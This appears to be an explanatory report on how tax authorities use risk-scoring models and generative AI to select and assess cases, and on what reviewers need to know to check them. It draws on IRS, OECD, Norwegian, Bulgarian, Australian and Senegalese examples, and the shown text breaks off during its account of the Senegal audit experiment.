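# Skills and oversight capacity in tax authorities that use AI for case selection and assessment

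## How models select and assess tax cases, and where people check them

Income tax and value added tax (VAT) are based on figures that taxpayers report themselves. To check these figures, a tax authority has to examine the taxpayer's records in a tax audit, which takes officials' time, and officials are scarce. Audit and verification work occupies close to 30% of staff on average in the 58 tax administrations that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares each year, according to the OECD's *Compliance management* (2025). According to the full volume, *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), 60% of administrations report falling staff numbers, and the population per tax official grew by about 15% between 2014 and 2023.

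Case selection means choosing which taxpayers or returns to examine. A model helps by giving each return a risk score, a number used to rank taxpayers by expected non-compliance. How good a ranking is depends on what the authority wants from its audits. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog over the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes a pilot of a new model for selecting individual returns. The model was expected to bring in more tax per hour of audit work, but also to lead to more no-change audits, which end without altering the tax owed. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

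Assessment determines the tax owed or the value to be taxed. Authorities use models here too, most visibly to value property. The OECD's *Verification and compliance management* (2023) gives an example from Sweden, where the tax agency found that timber stocks were among the least realistic figures in its valuations of agricultural property and now takes them from maps that combine land-survey data with field measurements. An assessment error can change the tax bill directly, whereas a selection error subjects a compliant taxpayer to an audit.

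Reviewers are the officials who check a model's output before it affects any taxpayer. An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the model.

### Four kinds of model

Expert rules are conditions that officials write themselves, and anyone who can read a rule can check it by hand. Tanzania, for example, linked sales data from electronic fiscal devices (cash registers that report to the authority) to its taxpayer records and built a flag for VAT discrepancies. Officers can then compare customers' receipts with sellers' invoices, as Mittra, Siwale and colleagues explain in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*.

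A statistical score is calculated with a formula whose weights come from the results of earlier audits. A higher score indicates a more promising audit. The IRS has ranked individual returns since 1969 with the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), which depends on a programme of research audits designed to represent all taxpayers.

Learning models find more intricate patterns. Supervised models learn from labelled cases, such as past audit results. *Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks* (Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2021) presents one built for Bulgaria, which combines many small decision trees with a map of which companies trade with each other. Unsupervised models look for unusual cases without using labels. One IRS model calculates an expected amount for every completed line of a return and gives a higher risk score to lines where the reported figure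 is further from that amount. An unusual return is not necessarily non-compliant, since an honest taxpayer can have an unusual year.

Generative tools produce text. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) uses Microsoft's Copilot to search public information about overseas sellers and write a profile of each.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose, which affects every count of "AI" in tax. IRS managers told TIGTA that DIF is not AI, but TIGTA classes it as supervised learning. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, lists 126 AI uses at the IRS, but federal guidance required agencies to count every regression model in 2023 and dropped that requirement in 2024.

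### How many authorities use AI, and for what

In 2016, 9% of administrations in the OECD's comparison used AI. By 2023, 69% did, and another 24% were putting it in place. *From mechanics to machine learning* (OECD, 2026) combines these two groups into "over 90%". Administrations report these figures themselves, and the OECD does not formally validate them. The comparison also over-represents richer countries. Mittra and colleagues cite a figure of 48.5% for AI use in the OECD's separate inventory of tax technology, which covers 108 administrations.

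The inventory also records what administrations use AI for. For 2024, the OECD gives 74.4% for detecting evasion and fraud and 64.1% for risk assessment. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a set of slides for an OECD forum on VAT, also gives 43.6% for helping officials make administrative decisions and 41% for recommending actions. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 39, which suggests that the base is the administrations that use AI. If so, 25 administrations use it for risk assessment, fewer than half of the 58.

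Tax authorities are starting to use generative AI in the work that precedes an audit. At the same forum, in January 2026, an ATO official gave a talk titled *Artificial intelligence for compliance risk management in domestic and cross-border trade*, which described how a team of nine manages the risk that overseas sellers fail to pay Australia's goods and services tax. The team used to rank sellers by sales and research the largest 600 by hand, which took ten weeks. With Copilot writing the profiles and staff validating them, the same number took 3.5 hours. The team planned to test whether Copilot could also set risk ratings and "potentially select cases". The official also mentioned agentic AI, which can carry out a chain of steps by itself, as a way to automate the whole process, depending on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. At the time of the talk, the team's risk categories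 for unregistered sellers were still simple rules about sales and growth, with red for new or fast-growing sellers above A$5 million a year.

### One return, from filing to feedback

Suppose a self-employed electrician in the United States files an individual return with unusually high but genuine vehicle costs. If a model selects this return, who could notice that the selection was a false flag, meaning that the taxpayer was compliant?

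The return enters a database next to records from banks, customers and other agencies. A mistake here might put somebody else's income under the electrician's name. The staff who join the datasets are best placed to catch it because they see names, identifiers and missing fields in bulk, though they have no reason to look at vehicle costs. Merging can affect a large share of records, and each wrong merge credits one firm with another's sales. When the Australian team merged seller lists from four banks, matching on names alone shrank the list by 51%, and also matching on emails, phone numbers, industries and countries brought the reduction to 60%.

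The model then gives each case a score. Data scientists can see how scores are distributed across taxpayers and how the model performs on old audits, but they don't see individual taxpayers' records, such as an electrician's invoices. The IRS ran such tests before it launched its newer models, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that it lacked sufficient processes for judging whether the models, once in use, did better than earlier methods.

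Returns move to the next stage in descending order of DIF score, down to a threshold. The manager who sets the threshold sees volumes and available staff. Non-compliant taxpayers who score below it are missed cases, and nobody normally checks the returns in that range. Random audits can find these cases, and so can a deliberate review of low-scoring returns. After a GAO recommendation, the IRS began to review a sample of large partnership returns in which its model had found no risk.

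After DIF selected an individual return, an employee used to screen it, a step the IRS calls classification. In classification, an employee reads the return, decides which issues, if any, deserve an audit, and decides what type of employee should do it. For individual returns that DIF selects, the IRS now uses the line-by-line model described above to choose the issues. Managers told TIGTA that the IRS made the change because different employees had reached different results on the same pool of returns and because the work kept people away from audits. The change freed 14 classifiers, whose extra audits the IRS expected to bring in about $26 million a year. The model now sends its top three issues along with the return. If vehicle costs are among them, the auditor or the auditor's manager is the first official who can question whether the costs are plausible.

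For corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, the IRS uses an unsupervised model to pick out anomalous returns. Human classifiers then judge the risk without seeing the model's scores. This keeps their judgment independent, but it also means that they can reject a return without being able to say where the score went wrong. For the largest partnerships, the IRS started with 1,617 candidates for tax year 2021 and sent 150 returns to classifiers. It selected 82 returns for audit, including three that were not among the 150, so 71 of the returns sent to classifiers were not selected. The counts alone do not show whether this was because the classifiers thought the model was wrong or because the audit teams lacked capacity.

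Case assignment deserves more attention than it gets. A manager who assigns cases can see both the file and the experience of the staff, and may send a doubtful return to someone able to question it. The IRS uses its corporate anomaly model to choose training cases for new auditors, so the people who learn firsthand whether the model was right are among the agency's least experienced staff.

The auditor sees the case more fully than anyone else in the sequence. They can ask for the electrician's receipts and mileage records, drop issues the model flagged and add others. If the records support the costs, the case closes as a no-change audit. In the OECD's comparison, about 60% of audits lead to an adjustment, so about 40% end with no change. Some of those cases will have been flagged wrongly, and in others the auditor will have failed to find misreporting that was there.

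If the auditor wrongly disallows the costs, the assessment will be wrong. The closing report lists each adjustment by issue and amount, so a manager can question the reasoning without having seen the receipts. The electrician, who knows the bill is wrong, can appeal to an official able to weigh the evidence from both sides. Models are used in appeals too. The OECD's *Tax administration* describes a system in Brazil that groups similar appeals and suggests text to the officers who decide them. Appeals correct only errors that overcharge taxpayers, because a taxpayer whom the model missed has nothing to appeal.

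The last step is to feed the result back into the model. TIGTA found that the IRS did not always do this, partly because of timing. For tax year 2021, the earliest audits began in October 2022, and the model that picks issues to audit made its final run in February 2023. Most audits had not finished by then, because corporate audits take more than a year on average. Models can also lack new results when officials stop acting. The ATO paused its firmer debt-collection measures during the pandemic, and some of the models that chose debtors for those measures became less accurate because they lacked recent outcomes.

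The electrician's case followed one of many routes to an audit. Only about 29% of the field audits that the relevant IRS division closed in fiscal year 2023 began with a DIF score. The IRS uses more than 100 business systems and 700 methods to select cases, according to the Star-Telegram's account of a document that Tax Notes obtained.

### Sifting in Bulgaria

Flagging returns can leave people with much work to do before an audit, as it did in Bulgaria. Alexopoulos and colleagues used data on 312,762 VAT-registered taxpayers from 2016 and 2017, and described the revenue agency's procedure as of 2021. Each month, rules marked about 15,000 returns as high-risk. People then narrowed these to 500 for audit, and the audits identified about 100 taxpayers as part of a VAT fraud.

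Officials, then, set aside 29 of every 30 flagged returns before any audit began, and one audit in five confirmed fraud. It is tempting to divide 100 by 15,000 and conclude that the rules were right less than 1% of the time. That would be a mistake, because nobody audited the other 14,500. Some of them may have been fraudulent, and the officials who set them aside had no way of learning so. (This is the problem of selective labels: an authority knows true outcomes only for the taxpayers it audits.)

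Alexopoulos and colleagues proposed their model as a fully automated replacement for human selection. Of the 200 taxpayers it ranked highest for December 2017, 100 entered the agency's risk list for the first time that month, as did 40 of the top 50. These are strong results for a model that screens a whole country's VAT returns, but they measure agreement with the agency's own risk list, which the agency compiles from past fraud cases and operational knowledge. A high score means the model can anticipate the agency's suspicions. The test doesn't show whether the model would catch frauds that the agency overlooks or avoid flagging firms that the agency wrongly suspects.

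### Presence, capacity and detection

Tax authorities often respond to concerns about models by saying that an official makes the final decision, but this treats three conditions as one when each needs its own evidence.

Presence means that a person is part of the process and has the authority to override the model. Procedures and organisation charts can establish this. The American auditor who may disregard the three issues the model flags is present in this sense, as are the Bulgarian officials who cut 15,000 returns to 500.

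Capacity means that the person checking a case has the skill, information and time to do so. Time is the easiest of these to estimate. If an official spent ten minutes on each Bulgarian return, the monthly sift would take 2,500 hours, or about sixteen people working full time. In Australia, if the 3.5 hours for 600 profiles include validation and all nine team members did nothing else during that time, they spent about three minutes on each profile. That may be enough to confirm a company's legal name and postal address, but it is very little time to decide whether the company owes tax.

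Detection means that the reviewer rejects the model's output when it is wrong and keeps it when it is right. Override rates don't measure this, since a reviewer who rejected half the cases at random would still have a high rate. To detect errors, reviewers need some independent knowledge of the truth. The Australian team had a little, because it had profiled sellers by hand for years. A team that had never done so would have had nothing to compare the output with. The Australian team noticed that when staff gave Copilot more than about 20 companies in one prompt, the results became inconsistent and often fell short of the manual profiles.

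TIGTA proposed a broader check on individual returns, in which the IRS would compare the issues its model recommends with the issues auditors pursue and see which produce additional tax. This could reveal issues the model misses, which auditors add and which regularly produce additional tax, as well as false alarms, which the model keeps recommending without result. The comparison would not detect problems that neither the model nor the auditor raised, or show whether an auditor agreed with the model or simply worked through its list. The IRS accepted the underlying recommendation to use audit results to monitor and refine its models, subject to staffing constraints.

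## What a reviewer must know to challenge a risk score

In most of the IRS's compliance and fraud tools, the model supplies a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). To decide against the model, the official needs grounds for thinking the score is wrong. The score can rank a compliant taxpayer too high or a non-compliant one too low. It can also overstate the probability of non-compliance even when the ranking is right. The model may rely on a proxy variable, reflect a tax law that has since changed, or have been trained only on the kinds of taxpayer the authority used to audit. A reviewer needs to know how to spot these errors, and much of that is simple arithmetic.

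### Flags, false flags and missed cases

In an invented example, a tax authority receives 100,000 returns, of which 5,000 are wrong by enough to matter for the tax. That 5% is the base rate, the share of non-compliant returns before anyone looks at a score. The model flags 4,000 returns.

| | Materially wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,400 | 92,600 | 96,000 |
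| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged returns that really are wrong, is 1,600 out of 4,000, or 40%. Auditing returns picked at random would find errors in only 5%, so an auditor would be mistaken to dismiss the model as useless because six in ten flagged returns are in order. But an auditor who assumes that every flagged return is wrong will be mistaken more often than right.

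The base rate explains how both can be true. Correct returns outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so the model produces more false flags than true ones even though it flags only 2.5% of correct returns. In a group where only 1% of returns were wrong, if the model flagged the same shares of wrong and correct returns, its precision would fall to about 11%. A reviewer who moves to another tax or type of taxpayer therefore can't assume that flags are as reliable as before.

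Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that flagged no returns would classify 95% of them correctly, which is more than the 94.2% this model achieves.

Real selection methods also produce many false flags. An earlier TIGTA review found that nearly half of the corporate returns that the IRS selected with an older model and closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended with no change. The IRS uses this no-change rate as a key measure of selection. It is roughly one minus precision, provided auditors find the errors that exist. IRS managers told TIGTA that no-change audits tend to close faster than others, so the early figures for a tax year can make the selection look worse than it was.

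### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the authority in the example can carry out only 2,400 audits and asks a reviewer to cut the 4,000 flags to that number. Reviewer A reads the files and often recognises a false flag, while Reviewer B dismisses 40% of the flags at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags dismissed, out of 2,400 | 1,440 (60%) | 960 (40%) |
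| True flags dismissed, out of 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 640 (40%) |
| Override rate | 40% | 40% |
| Cases left for audit | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Wrong returns among them | 1,440 | 960 |
| Precision after review | 60% | 40% |

For the same number of audits, A's choices catch 480 more wrong returns than B's and spare 480 more compliant taxpayers an audit. B's choices are no better than random ones. A manager who looked only at override rates would think the two officials were equally independent-minded.

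The override rate alone doesn't measure a reviewer's skill or deference to the model. A reviewer who overrides only 5% of flags may be approving the rest after a glance, or may be checking carefully and finding that the model is usually right.

The measure that does is the gap between the override rate when the model is wrong and the override rate when it is right. A's rates are 60% and 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points, while B's are both 40%, a gap of zero. Medical statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests. Reporting both rates as well as the gap is useful because a third reviewer who approved every flag would also have a gap of zero, with both rates at 0%. That reviewer defers to the model while B guesses, so they need different help.

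Authorities don't normally collect the information needed to calculate these rates, because nobody audits the cases a reviewer dismisses. They could get it by auditing a random sample of those cases. If the authority audited 200 of A's 1,600 dismissed cases, it should find about 20 wrong returns, compared with about 80 for B. Scaling up those results and adding the outcomes of the 2,400 ordinary audits gives all the figures in the table.

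Such a sample takes little work when officials can do the audits from a desk. It is much harder for the large partnerships that the IRS selects with a model. The first 82 of these returns under audit averaged more than $10 billion in assets, and an audit can take several years.

### Random audits find what nobody flagged

Neither reviewer sees the 3,400 missed cases. A's skill at reading files doesn't help here, because A receives only the flagged ones. To learn about the rest, the authority has to audit some taxpayers chosen at random.

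Random audits select taxpayers by chance, so the share of wrong returns in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole group. If the authority in the example audited 1,000 of its 96,000 unflagged returns at random, it would expect to find about 35 wrong ones and could infer that the model had missed around 3,400. That estimate has a wide margin of error, with a range of roughly 2,300 to 4,500. The main objection to random audits is that most of them fall on compliant taxpayers, about 965 of the 1,000 in this case.

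Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Norwegian Tax Administration, describe in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (2019) how Norway used random audits to build a risk model. The authority fills in wage earners' tax returns using reports from employers and banks, and wage earners can then add their own deductions. In 2013 it identified about 310,000 taxpayers who had claimed large amounts under one or two of 29 kinds of deduction, such as travel to work or interest on debt. It drew a random sample of 15,000 of them and audited them from the office.

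Auditors adjusted about 20% of the returns in the sample. The authority's ordinary checks, which relied on computer-generated flags, continued for everyone, but led to adjustments for only 5.6% of comparable taxpayers outside the sample. The sample was random, so the difference between the two rates measures how many cases the ordinary checks missed, which was roughly 15 in every 100 taxpayers. These taxpayers had made claims that an auditor would reject. The ordinary checks found about a quarter of the returns that needed adjusting but 45% of the money involved, because the flags tended to pick out larger errors.

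The authority then trained a model on the audit results, using about 50 characteristics of each taxpayer, including past filings. Auditors had adjusted 5% of returns in the lowest quarter of the model's score range and more than 40% in the highest quarter. These figures may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because it was trained on the same audits. Even in the highest quarter, auditors accepted the deductions of more than half of the people.

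### Reading the number itself

Løyland and colleagues describe the Norwegian scores as probabilities of non-compliance. Such scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of taxpayers who score 0.8 are non-compliant. The Norwegian figures suggest that these scores were not calibrated. The average score was 0.38, but auditors adjusted only about 20% of returns. Among returns that scored from 0.75 to 1, the share adjusted was much closer to 40% than to the 75% or more that the scores would imply.

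The scores may be too high because data scientists often give the rarer non-compliant cases extra weight in training, which pushes all scores up. Or the scores could be about right, but only if the office audits missed nearly half of the misreporting.

A poorly calibrated score misleads a reviewer who reads 0.8 as an 80% probability and so sees little point in challenging it. Poor calibration does no harm when an authority just takes cases in order of score, because only the ranking matters. A short table next to the score, showing what past audits found in each score band, would prevent the misreading.

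Reviewers also need to know how the cut-off was set. For the 2014 tax year, the Norwegian authority audited about 6,500 taxpayers who scored above a threshold, which was 0.82 in two rounds and 0.92 in a third. Løyland and colleagues say that the number of audits depends on the budget, so a taxpayer who scored 0.81 was not audited because the authority had run out of staff time. They estimate that an audit of this kind cost about 1,330 kroner and would have paid for itself at any score above 0.2, counting the smaller deductions that people claimed in the years after being corrected.

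That estimate doesn't settle where the threshold should be. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) points out that any threshold favours one kind of error over the other, and which error is worse depends on the use. In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to a further test, while a missed tumour may kill. When the state uses its coercive powers, a false alarm can lead an official to treat an innocent person as a suspect.

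Norwegian desk audits are closer to the screening case. Officials could often approve a deduction from information they already held, and many compliant taxpayers never learned that anyone had checked them. A threshold of 0.2 might be reasonable for such audits, but it would be much harder to defend for audits that involve visits to the premises and months of letters.

### How past audits shape future scores

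Outcomes are known only for audited taxpayers, a problem called selective labels, and this can create a feedback loop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 builders and 10,000 restaurant owners, and that 10% of each group misreport. The authority has always suspected builders, so it audits 900 of them and only 100 restaurant owners. It finds 90 cases among the builders and 10 among the restaurant owners.

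Risk scores depend on how data scientists treat taxpayers who weren't audited. If builders are audited nine times as often as restaurant owners, and 10% of those audited in each trade are noncompliant, counting unaudited taxpayers as compliant makes builders look nine times as risky. The model then directs more audits to builders, auditors find more cases there, and the next round of data is even more skewed. Training the model only on audited taxpayers gives both trades a rate of 10% and prevents this loop, but only while auditors keep visiting a representative sample of restaurants. Once they visit only suspicious-looking restaurants, or none, the data can no longer correct a mistaken belief about the rest.

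Reviewers' decisions also affect the training data. If the authority records returns as compliant when reviewers dismiss their flags, reviewer B from the earlier example adds 640 wrong returns to the data as compliant, and reviewer A adds 160. The authority should therefore record the outcome of a dismissed case as unknown.

The same problem weakens a common way of testing models, which is to check them against past audit results. These tests leave out the returns that nobody chose to audit, where a new model might add the most. The IRS relied on such tests for its model for mid-sized corporations and did not run a randomised trial, although IRS staff told TIGTA that such a trial is the highest standard.

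Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied how much randomness an authority needs. The team, which included IRS staff, treated the results of American random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustment brought in good revenue but badly biased the estimate of non-compliance across the population, because the model was trained on people unlike those whose behaviour it was estimating. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias.

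The paper's own method gives risky returns a higher chance of selection while keeping that chance known for every return. Each audit finding is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 returns. This makes the estimate of overall non-compliance unbiased but increases its random variation. In the simulations, the method raised about as much revenue as the alternatives.

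When the team did this work, the IRS drew about 15,000 returns a year at random for the research audits behind DIF, which examine a return almost line by line. The IRS does not use ordinary audits to build DIF, which protects it from the loop. But the number of random audits had been falling, and the programme was under pressure to shrink further. Good records matter as much as the number of audits, because a sample can represent the population only if someone can reconstruct how the authority drew it. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the models it used to choose returns for this programme.

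### Proxies and changes in the law

A proxy variable stands in for something the model can't observe or isn't supposed to use. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a system used in American criminal justice to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. It wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, which some researchers traced to the use of past arrests as an input. Although Black and white Americans used marijuana at about the same rate, Black Americans were arrested for marijuana offences more often, so the number of arrests was partly a measure of police activity.

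The number of past tax adjustments has the same weakness, because it depends on how often the authority audited a taxpayer as well as on how the taxpayer behaved. A taxpayer with three adjustments from ten audits may be no less compliant than one who has never been audited, but a model that counts adjustments without counting audits will rank the first one as riskier.

Deleting a suspect variable often isn't enough, since others may carry the same information. Postcode, trade and family size together can reveal a good deal about someone's origins. An individual auditor is unlikely to notice this, because one person's caseload is too small to show a pattern. An analyst can see it by comparing false flags across groups, but needs outcomes from random audits to do so properly. Auditors may know why an input might be innocent, for instance that firms in a certain trade often file late because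 their customers pay late.

The model's target can also be a proxy, as when an anomaly model treats an unusual return as a risky one. The IRS's pilot model for selecting individual returns adds the assumption that, on many lines, non-compliant taxpayers understate income and overstate expenses. This assumption is sensible and helps the model ignore harmless oddities, but a reviewer should know about it because a taxpayer who shifts income between years, or overstates it to qualify for a credit, may not fit. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues argue that turning a public goal into a quantity for a model to optimise takes both mathematical and subject knowledge. Few people have both, so tax specialists need to help the data scientists choose the target.

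Drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Changes in tax law can cause it. If a government introduced a generous deduction for electric vans, for example, a model trained on earlier years would flag honest claims because their vehicle costs would be unusually high compared with its training data. TIGTA, citing GAO guidance, says that agencies should re-evaluate models after major changes in tax law and decide in advance how much drift they will accept.

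Retraining each year solves part of the problem. The IRS trains its corporate anomaly model on the most recent tax year, and it runs its model for individual returns about six times a year as more returns arrive. After a few runs, the new deduction would look normal. But if half the claimants had misunderstood the rules and claimed too much, the inflated claims would look normal too, because the model learns what is usual rather than what is lawful.

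When tax law changes, a lawyer can know that the model is about to go wrong before any data show it. The lawyer knows when the new law takes effect and can tell the modelling team which lines of the return will change meaning. Auditors can notice the problem next, when they receive the first odd flags. Data scientists see it last, because their outcome statistics depend on finished audits.

### What reason codes and explanations can tell a reviewer

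Some systems attach reason codes to a score, short labels for the inputs that raised it most. The three issues that the IRS model sends with an individual return serve a similar purpose. For the self-employed electrician with high but genuine vehicle costs, one label might be "vehicle expenses".

The label helps the auditor decide where to start. They can check that the cost figure matches the return and that the file contains no other taxpayer's data. They can also ask whether the taxpayer's work explains the costs, as it would for an electrician who serves farms across a large rural area. The label doesn't show whether the costs are genuine, what information the model lacked, or how far the score would drop if the costs were ordinary. The IRS doesn't always treat such signals as reasons to audit a particular item. Managers in its large-business division told TIGTA that their corporate model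 scores every line of a return, but that these scores do not translate into issues for audit.

How fully anyone can explain a score depends on the model. A simple linear formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so anyone with the list of weights can work out exactly how much vehicle costs added to the score. DIF is a modified linear formula. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees, or a neural network with many layers, has no fixed weight for each input. Software can still produce an explanation afterwards, for instance by changing one input at a time and recording how the score moves, or by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. These explanations are approximations, and two methods can attribute the same score to different inputs.

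Tax Adviser objects to relying on explanations of this kind because an official who explains an opaque model's decision is reverse engineering it. The official can say why they think the model produced its output, but that is different from why it actually did, so the explanation "inevitably involves a degree of speculation". The article also describes the software tools as too unreliable to provide certainty. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues agree that such methods still have significant limitations, and add that people who can't learn the reasoning behind a decision can't be confident that it was properly made.

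The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the official has to justify. *AI in tax administration* is mainly about models that would make discretionary decisions themselves, such as setting a penalty. In those cases the model's reasons are the reasons for the decision, so a guess at them isn't good enough. But an auditor who disallows the electrician's vehicle costs does so because of missing receipts or private journeys, and whether those reasons are valid doesn't depend on the score. As Nezhad Nisi and colleagues write, "a prediction is not a promise or proof", so an auditor who can't give such reasons can't use the model's flag as a substitute.

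Taxpayers who ask why the authority chose them raise a different question. If an electrician suspects that the model unfairly flags people from a certain neighbourhood, receipts are irrelevant and an after-the-fact explanation of one score is weak evidence either way. Comparing false-flag rates between neighbourhoods, based on random audits, would answer the question much better and requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

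### Who needs to know what

No single official needs all of this knowledge, and published competency frameworks already divide tax work into roles. The *Career Framework* (2026) of HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority, covers a profession of about 17,000 people. It lists data analysis, risk analysis and logical reasoning among the skills that apply broadly across roles and grades, and its five professional standards include financial interpretation and the management of tax compliance and risk. The European Commission's *TaxCompEU*, a framework for EU tax administrations, has separate role descriptions for tax audit, risk management, and tax policy and law.

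International organisations approach the matter from the technology side. The OECD expects existing staff to need technical expertise in areas from data analytics to cyber security, and its slides on trustworthy AI list a shortage of relevant skills among the key challenges. The IMF's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (2024) covers staff training as well as strategy and regulation. Aslett, Cantens and colleagues (2025) recommend the IMF note for its ten actions to promote responsible use and for its method, tailored to tax and customs, of assessing the risks of a proposed AI system.

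A heading such as "data analysis" does not specify what an auditor should understand about a risk score. In the table below, the second column comes from these published documents, and the third and fourth are inferences from the errors described above.

| Role | Published frameworks | Must know (inferred) | Must be able to do (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | HMRC: data analysis, logical reasoning, financial interpretation. European Commission: a tax audit role | How many flags of this type usually prove false; that a score is not evidence | Test a reason code against the records; look for an innocent explanation; record which issues they dropped or added, and why |
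| Selection analyst | HMRC: risk analysis, management of compliance and risk. European Commission: a risk management role | Base rates; what the threshold leaves out; which past audits supplied the labels | Work out precision for each score band; draw random samples from unflagged and dismissed cases |
| Data scientist | OECD: expertise in data analytics. HMRC: explaining complex information | Calibration, proxies, drift and selective labels; enough tax law to choose a sensible target | Compare false flags across groups; keep unaudited cases from counting as compliant; say how reliable an explanation is |
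| Lawyer or appeals officer | HMRC: understanding and application of tax. European Commission: a tax policy and law role | Which decisions the law allows a model to make; the difference between reasons for a tax bill and reasons for selection | Warn the modelling team before a law changes; ask which data and model version produced a score; reject a score offered as proof |
| Accountable manager | HMRC: quality assurance and performance measurement. IMF: AI risk assessment | What false flags and missed cases cost; why an override rate proves little | Set and justify the threshold; pay for random audits; compare overrides when the model is wrong and when it is right |

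Lawyers who review risk scores need to know whether the law allows a model to make the decision, an issue that has already come up in court. In *Marano v HMRC* (2024), a judge in the English Court of Appeal remarked that section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". *Tax Adviser* cites the remark to argue that Britain needs new legislation before a model can make discretionary tax decisions. An appeals officer who didn't know this could spend a long time assessing whether a model's decision was reasonable without asking whether the model was allowed to make it.

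Managers also have to give the others a way to report problems. Tax Adviser reports that HMRC's Professional Standards Committee, an advisory body, asked for defined routes for staff to escalate errors and have them acknowledged and corrected. An auditor may notice that every van owner in the district has been flagged, which the data scientists may not discover for a year, but the observation is of no use if the auditor can record it only in a case file.

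Both frameworks grade skills on four levels, from awareness to expert. The European Commission says the level required for a role should reflect how important the skill is to that role and how often the role uses it. By that test, auditors need a working command of precision and reason codes, which they deal with in every flagged case, and only an awareness of calibration. They don't need to know how to build a model. The selection analyst needs the most demanding combination of skills, because the role requires enough statistics to question the data scientists and enough knowledge of tax practice to understand the auditors' complaints.

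## The Senegal experiment comparing inspectors with a risk score

Officials can override a model by leaving a selected case undone until the year ends, without openly rejecting it. In a field experiment in Senegal that compared audit cases chosen by a risk score with cases inspectors had picked themselves, inspectors often did this with the score's cases.

The experiment covered the audit programmes of 2018 to 2020. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), which has the latest results, reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the score had selected it, and that score-selected audits detected 47% less evasion. An earlier paper by the same team, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (2022), describes the design in detail and gives initial results that looked much more favourable to the score.

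### A formula that inspectors could read

Before 2018, inspectors at Senegal's tax authority chose every audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and may request information for up to 12 months. To propose full audits, each unit filled in a form for every firm, and a committee approved the list. Desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, needed only a proposal to the unit's director. Inspectors tended to avoid small firms and firms they had recently audited, but they followed no fixed rule.

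To build the score, the researchers merged firms' tax declarations with information about them from third parties: customs data, government payments to suppliers and, in later years, VAT annexes in which firms list their dealings with each other. The researchers used two kinds of indicator.

A discrepancy is a conflict between sources about the same firm. Suppose a trader declares sales of 200 million CFA francs over several years, while its imports came to 180 million and its wages to 60 million. Either the trader has been losing a lot of money or it has left out sales. An anomaly is a difference between a firm and others of similar size in the same sector. For example, a petrol retailer might have a much lower profit rate than its peers. The retailer may just be badly run, so the team gave anomalies less weight than discrepancies.

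Each year, a firm received one to ten points for each discrepancy, depending on the size of the discrepancy, and one point for each anomaly where it fell in the most extreme tenth of its group. Its score for the year was the weighted sum of these points, and its total score added up four years, with recent years counting slightly more. The final version used four discrepancies and six anomalies. The researchers chose the weights by judgment and used past audit results only to help decide which indicators to keep.

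The team chose a formula over a machine-learning model because inspectors had to be able to understand why a firm scored highly and, if necessary, explain it to the taxpayer. Training data was also limited, because digitised audit results were scarce and came only from firms that inspectors had chosen. At an early stage, the team tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It predicted past evasion about as well as the formula but was much harder to interpret.

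### Two lists of firms

Each year the inspectors chose firms first. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax centre by risk score and selected those with the highest scores, usually as many as the inspectors had picked. If a firm was already on the inspectors' list, the researchers took the next one in the ranking instead. A committee removed some recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies before the lists went out.

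The units chose half of the full audits, and the other half were chosen using the risk score. For desk audits, the 2022 paper's introduction gives a split of 45% chosen by the inspector, 45% by the score and 10% at random, while its design section gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The figures may differ because the random share changed from year to year. In the paper's tallies, random cases made up about a quarter of the desk programme in 2018, a sixth in 2019 and none in 2020, or roughly 10% overall.

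The experiment involved less randomisation than the term might suggest. Inspectors and the risk score each selected their own firms, rather than firms being randomly assigned to one group or the other. This is a fair way to compare two methods of filling an audit programme, but the two groups contain different firms.

Inspectors also knew which cases they had selected, because their spreadsheets marked the others as "New methods", a label that covered both score-selected and random cases. The researchers put each inspector's cases in random order to stop inspectors from starting with the ones they had selected. The Director General signed a guideline telling staff to follow that order, but the researchers couldn't enforce it. The law also didn't allow the researchers to pay inspectors for working through the score-selected cases.

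### What inspectors did with the score's cases

The estimates changed considerably between versions.

| Version | Shortfall in score-selected audits carried out | Evasion that score-selected audits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 4 percentage points (12 for full audits) | No significant difference in amount |
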